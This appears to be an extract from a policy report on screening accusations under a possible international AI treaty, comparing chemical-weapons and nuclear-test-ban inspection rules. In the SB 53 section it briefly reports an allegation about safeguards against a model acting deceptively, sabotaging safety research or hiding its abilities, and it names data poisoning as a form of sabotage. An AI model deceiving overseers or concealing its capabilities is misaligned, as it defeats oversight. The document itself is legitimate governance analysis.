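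American accusations that Chinese developers copied American models show how hard it is to separate motive from evidence. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train its own. Developers call this distillation, and OpenAI's terms forbid using it to build a competing product. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was substantial evidence for the charge. DeepSeek later replied that it had trained its base model on web pages and e-books. It said some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately added such material.

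OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek deliberately copied its models may be true, but OpenAI competes with DeepSeek and would benefit from restrictions on it, which is a reason to check the evidence rather than rely on OpenAI's word. A Chinese model sometimes calling itself ChatGPT is fairly weak evidence of deliberate copying, because a model trained on web pages containing ChatGPT's answers might do the same. Records of thousands of linked accounts used to ask systematic questions would be much stronger evidence. But OpenAI holds those records, so outsiders would need access to them to judge the accusation.

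Copying a model is also a commercial grievance, and neither IDAIS nor the Global Call makes it a red line. A government could still try to turn a complaint about copying into a charge of crossing a red line by arguing that the copy lacks the original's safeguards and so helps people make weapons. Proof of copying would not establish that claim, so the secretariat would need separate evidence, such as tests of the copied model.

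### Force against AI development

Even a government that was 99% sure of a hidden training run would have little support in international law for bombing the data centre, unless it could also show that an armed attack was imminent. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen explain that a state may use force against another only with that state's consent, with the Security Council's authorisation, or in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. They conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States.

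An accuser could not establish an armed attack by stressing the developer's bad intentions. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) explains that the ICJ identifies an armed attack by its "scale and effects", not by the attacker's motives or choice of weapon. A rogue AI that destroyed a power grid might meet that test. But if the system was running in a country whose government had not released it and did not control it, a victim that struck it there would be using force against a state that had attacked nobody. Some governments claim a right to do this when the host state is unwilling or unable to stop an attack, but others reject the claim even for human attackers. An accuser looking for a pretext could exaggerate both the danger from the AI and the host government's inability to stop it.

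Sabotage is legally easier because, Corn and Jensen think, most cyber operations would fall below the level of force, including data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). They think some carefully limited operations might not break any rule of international law, though they stress that they are not recommending them. A state that wanted to slow a rival could therefore act secretly without anyone declaring a breach, and a treaty's threshold would not restrain it unless the treaty also covered sabotage.

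MIRI's draft treaty would go further than current law by allowing its parties to attack a project on "credible evidence" that it is building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran. The strikes are a poor precedent for a treaty meant to keep pretexts out, because critics dispute their legality. Parties to the draft might argue that they had consented to such attacks in advance, but that argument would not cover countries outside it. The Charter's obligations also override those of any other treaty.

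### Whether a higher threshold would help

Defenders of low thresholds reply that powerful states find pretexts whatever the rules are. No treaty set Cheney's 1% threshold, and no international body had to approve it. If a government is determined to act, a stricter standard for the secretariat may do little except leave real breaches undeclared. In the hypothetical caseload of 200 doubtful cases, 62 of the 100 real breaches went undeclared at a 90% threshold.

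The reply works best for a great power willing to act alone. Most governments need other countries to join their sanctions and banks to enforce them, and an official finding makes that help easier to get. Even the United States and its allies thought it worth collecting 19 votes in Vienna. A low threshold would probably not cause many new wars, but it could give more accusers the official support they need for lesser measures, such as trade restrictions.

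Publishing the threshold could also expose some pretexts. Suppose a treaty requires 60% confidence for sanctions and makes each accuser state its prior, its evidence and its final estimate. A government that privately puts the chance of a breach at 5% must either admit it falls far short or defend a much higher figure in public. The one-percent doctrine would have been hard to defend under such a rule, because its supporters would have had to say they were 99% sure there was no plot. Other states could compare cases. A government that demands an inspection of its rival's data centre at 10% confidence but ignores an ally's at 40% is probably not acting out of concern about the danger.

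Nobody appears to have tested whether a published standard restrains accusers in this way, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. An accuser can say that its best evidence is secret, or choose a prior that produces the number it needs. Anyone fabricating a case can also see from a published figure how much evidence to fabricate.

Even so, the risk of pretexts depends on how much the accuser gains from the step a threshold triggers. An accuser gains almost nothing when the secretariat asks an operator to explain its power use, so it has little reason to abuse a 2% threshold for questions. It may gain a great deal from a pause, trade restrictions or an excuse to use force. States that fear pretexts should therefore keep low thresholds for steps that bring the accuser little advantage, and demand more proof as the possible gain rises.

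## Whether institutions can screen out bad accusations

A treaty can also let a council of states reject an accusation before inspectors act on it. Both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) do this. If the council can't agree, the inspection goes ahead under the Chemical Weapons Convention but not under the CTBT.

### Red light or green light

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any member state request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The requesting state sends its request, with the information behind its suspicion, to a 41-state Executive Council and to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention. The OPCW prepares a team and gives the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before the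 team arrives.

The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, three-quarters of all its members, or 31 states, must vote against it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The accuser and the accused can't vote, and the Council can't delay the team while it debates.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) would ban every nuclear explosion. Governments finished negotiating it in 1996, but it is not in force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. To request an inspection, an accuser would need readings from the treaty's monitoring stations or technical information from its own instruments. The accused state would have 72 hours to explain itself, and at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council would have to vote for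 the inspection.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, a commentary on the treaty, describes a long dispute over this rule. Some negotiators wanted a "red-light" process, in which an inspection goes ahead unless the Council stops it. Others wanted a "green-light" process, in which the Council must approve it, and some of them wanted a two-thirds majority. They compromised on 30 votes. The default reverses once an inspection has begun. The inspectors report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the Council votes to end it.

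| | Chemical Weapons Convention | CTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the Council to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Votes needed | 31 of 41 to stop the inspection | 30 of 51 to allow it |
| Effect of an abstention | Helps the accuser | Helps the accused |
| Arrival of inspectors | As soon as possible, with at least 12 hours' notice | Within six days of the request |
| Named penalties for abuse | Paying towards the inspection | Paying for preparations, losing the right to request inspections, losing the right to sit on the Council |

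The chemical rule risks unnecessary inspections, while the nuclear rule risks missed breaches. Suppose that 40% of each council thinks a request is justified, 30% thinks it is abusive and 30% doesn't want to take sides. Only the chemical inspection would go ahead, and it would do so even if 70% of its council thought the request abusive.

In the invented response ladder, an inspection was worthwhile above 6% confidence. Most inspections at that level would find nothing, and a council that had to approve each one would probably block many. This favours a red light for AI inspections, provided they do as little harm as assumed in the ladder. They might do more harm, because Daley warns that every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information.

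### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, even though governments have often accused each other of breaking it. The United States has accused Iran, for example, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. Some officials and analysts have worried that the procedure will stop deterring violations if nobody uses it.

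Two common explanations are that the accuser might have to reveal how it got its information and that the accused state might respond by requesting an inspection in return. An inspection that finds nothing can also be mistaken for proof of innocence. Suppose a government is 60% sure that a factory makes nerve agent, and that inspectors would find proof half the time if it does. If they find nothing, the government's confidence should fall only to 43%, but the accused state would announce that the inspectors had cleared it. An accuser who expects this may prefer to keep making the accusation without requesting an inspection.

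Governments have used force without first requesting an inspection. The United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and calls one of the targets questionable. An inspection could have checked that site, though it would have done less to deter further attacks, the allies' stated aim.

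The record therefore gives little help in choosing between the two defaults. The red-light rule has not led to a flood of abusive requests, or to any honest ones. The CTBT's green-light rule has never been applied to a real case. Open Nuclear Network (2024) notes that inspectors have practised on-site inspections under the treaty, while the treaty's procedure for asking a state to explain itself has received far less attention. That is a strange priority, because asking for an explanation takes far fewer resources and should happen more often.

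### Two complaints about biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no rule for rejecting abusive complaints. Members can call a consultative meeting or complain to the UN Security Council.

At Cuba's request, members met in Geneva in August 1997 to discuss its allegation that an American government aircraft had released *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, while flying over the island in October 1996. The United States said the pilot had only made smoke to show his position to a Cuban airliner. Most of the governments that submitted written opinions saw no link between the flight and the insects. In December, however, the officers of the meeting reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion because of the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time.

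In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The US and Ukrainian governments replied that the laboratories worked on public health. A consultative meeting in September ended without agreement, so Russia took its complaint to the Security Council and proposed that the Council's 15 members form a commission to investigate. The proposal failed on 2 November, with two of the nine votes it needed. Russia and China voted for it, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other 10 members abstained.

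The Security Council vote is very weak evidence about whether the complaint against the United States was true. Each of the three states that voted against the proposal can veto a Council resolution, so a true complaint would probably have failed too. Western governments called the charge disinformation, and if they were right, the Council did screen out a bad accusation.

Neither complaint led to an authoritative answer. This is bad for an honest accuser and also for a falsely accused state, because no independent body has examined the evidence and cleared its name.

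### Separating the facts from the vote

The OPCW handled one accusation differently, by investigating before its Executive Council voted. In 2017, Russia used its veto to end a UN-backed investigation into chemical attacks in Syria. The following year, the OPCW's members gave the organisation the power to identify who was responsible. A special team then examined several attacks from March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, it found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried them out. The Executive Council then approved a decision on Syria's chemical weapons by 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions.

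Syria's allies could still vote as they liked, but only after investigators had set out their evidence. The investigators also stated their standard of proof, so readers could tell they were not claiming certainty. But the process was slow, and the Council voted more than three years after the attacks.

The CTBT separates facts from judgement even more strictly. Its technical staff would collect and analyse data but could not say whether a country had complied. Each member would decide that for itself. This would protect the staff from political pressure, but governments could draw whichever conclusion suited them, even from a damning report. An AI secretariat would be more useful if it could at least publish how confident it was that a breach had occurred.

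A technical body can remove many bad accusations by checking whether any evidence exists. In the earlier example with 30% biased accusers, only 5% of about 347 accusations were correct. Suppose accusers must hand over their original readings, and the secretariat rejects every accusation not based on an alarm. About 67 accusations remain, of which 18 are correct, so the chance that each is correct rises to 27%. The secretariat would reject about 280 accusations without visiting a site or guessing at anyone's motives, and it would dismiss almost no real breaches.

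This works only if accusers can't fake their readings, so the secretariat should run the instruments itself where it can. Even then, it would have to investigate 49 honest false alarms. A rule that accepted only technical evidence, like the CTBT's, would exclude requests based on a whistleblower's testimony alone. That would be a mistake for AI, because whistleblowers may be useful before most monitoring devices are ready. The secretariat could instead interview the witness privately and look for records that support the account.

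No existing body has the necessary powers over AI. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, notes that the OPCW has 193 member states and relevant expertise but cannot make a private AI company submit its model tests for review. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules for developing and deploying advanced AI can be open to verification and independent audit. Regular audits would help the secretariat screen accusations by giving it records that predate them.

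The secretariat should also publish its reasons. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticises an American framework for reviewing new models before release, which the White House plans to keep secret. It notes that thresholds in export-control rules, such as the length of an encryption key, have long been public, while the government's methods of assessment have stayed classified. Under a treaty, the secretariat could likewise publish its threshold, its estimate and the main reasons for it, and show the secret evidence only to a few cleared reviewers. If it rejected a weak case against one country and accepted a similar case against another, other governments could ask why.

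### Penalties that deter the wrong accusers

Both treaties forbid unfounded requests, but neither punishes an accuser just for being wrong. A CTBT request that received 29 votes would fail, but the accuser would face no penalty unless the Council found the request frivolous or abusive.

A penalty for every failed accusation would deter honest accusers more than dishonest ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest government gains 10 units if an inspection proves it right and nothing otherwise, and that it has a 20% chance of being proved right. Another government wants to see inside its rival's data centre and gains 8 units from the inspection whatever it finds. If each loses 5 units when inspectors find nothing, the honest government expects to gain 2 units and lose 4, so it stays silent. The dishonest government makes a false accusation because it gains 8 units and loses 5, for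 a net gain of 3.

Now suppose the treaty charges an accuser 20 units only if the secretariat concludes that the accuser faked or withheld evidence. If the secretariat catches half of the dishonest accusers, a dishonest government can expect to gain 8 and lose 10. If it wrongly blames 5% of the honest accusers whose inspections find nothing, an honest government can expect to gain 2 and lose 0.8. The penalty then discourages the dishonest government but not the honest one, because the secretariat can usually tell them apart. If it wrongly blamed 15% instead of 5%, the honest government would expect to lose more than it gained.

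Financial penalties are also a weak deterrent for a rich state. The United States or China could pay for any number of inspections and might consider a look at a rival's newest cluster worth the money. The CTBT's other penalties would matter more to them, especially losing the right to request inspections. But while a state is suspended, its rival could cheat with less fear of being caught, so the secretariat would need the power to start inspections itself during that period.

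### Councils that vote by alliance

Governments often judge an accusation by who made it. Under the red-light rule of the OPCW's Council, 11 members who always support an ally's inspection requests are enough to keep any of those requests from being blocked, however abusive. Under the green-light rule of the CTBT's Council, 22 members who refuse to vote for an inspection of an ally could prevent every inspection of it, however strong the evidence.

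Past votes suggest that it is hard to get enough votes either to block a challenge inspection or to approve an inspection under the CTBT. 29 states voted for the decision on Syria, two fewer than are needed to block a challenge inspection. In June 2025, 54% of the IAEA Board's members supported its finding against Iran, but the CTBT requires 59% just to send inspectors.

The problem is worse in a treaty between two powers, like the one Daley imagines. If the United States and China must both agree to stop an inspection, each can inspect the other whenever it likes. MIRI's draft treaty instead requires both to agree before a challenge inspection can start, which lets each refuse every such inspection of its own sites.

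One solution is to take the decision away from the council. The two governments could agree in advance on a list of, say, 30 experts from other countries, and the secretariat could choose five by lot for each accusation. The panel would decide only whether the accuser had supplied the required evidence, which is easier to judge fairly than whether the accused is guilty. Both governments would have agreed to the list, so neither could easily dismiss the panel as hostile. But they might struggle to find 30 people who understood AI chips, had no ties to either side and could be trusted with secrets.

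A fixed quota of inspections, like the one in MIRI's draft, is simpler and needs no judge, but it doesn't protect the accused from an accuser willing to use the whole quota for commercial spying.

### A dispute about what the rule means

Technical screening can't settle a case where the two sides mainly disagree about the rule. In February 2026, The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk.

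The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework then required safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group claimed that OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before release (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before releasing the model.

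California's Attorney General enforces the law. A representative told Fortune that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but an investigation was only a possibility at that point. If an investigation supported the allegation, the penalties could reach millions of dollars.

Under this arrangement, anyone can make an accusation, but only a public official can take the company to court. A weak complaint causes the company some embarrassment but little other harm. But if the official does nothing and gives no reasons, the public can't tell whether the complaint was wrong or the office was too busy to pursue it.

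Penalising The Midas Project would also have been unfair even if OpenAI's reading was correct, because OpenAI's wording made the complaint reasonable. An AI treaty could prevent some of these disputes by letting developers and other states ask a legal panel what a rule means before a developer releases a model. If a developer chose not to ask, the panel could later interpret an ambiguous passage against that developer.

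### When a breach takes days

Both treaties may be too slow for AI. MIRI estimates that a banned run would take 280,000 chip-hours. A site with 2,000 H100 chips could finish one in just under the six days that the CTBT gives inspectors to arrive. A site with 10,000 chips could finish in 28 hours, long before the CTBT's Council had to vote. Even the OPCW's inspectors might arrive after the operator had copied the model elsewhere.

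Some traces of a nuclear explosion soon disappear, so the CTBT's negotiators let the Council consider a request while the accused state was still preparing its explanation. An AI treaty could go further and require no vote for the most urgent step, preserving the evidence. The operator would have to stop deleting records as soon as the secretariat confirmed that an accusation rested on a real alarm. This would be a very small burden on a compliant operator, and it would let inspectors investigate a run that had already finished.

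An inspection could go ahead under a red-light rule unless the expert panel stopped it within a day. Sanctions and breach findings should need a vote in favor, because at that stage delay usually does less harm and a mistake does more.

Emergency pauses are the hardest case because a run may finish while a pause is being debated, but automatic pauses let a rival use accusations to slow down a competitor. The treaty could allow an automatic three-day pause that ends unless the panel votes to extend it. That would limit the loss from each bad accusation to about a tenth of the loss from a 30-day pause, if losses grow steadily with time. Accusers would also need new evidence to pause the same site again. Otherwise, a rival could keep it shut down through repeated accusations.
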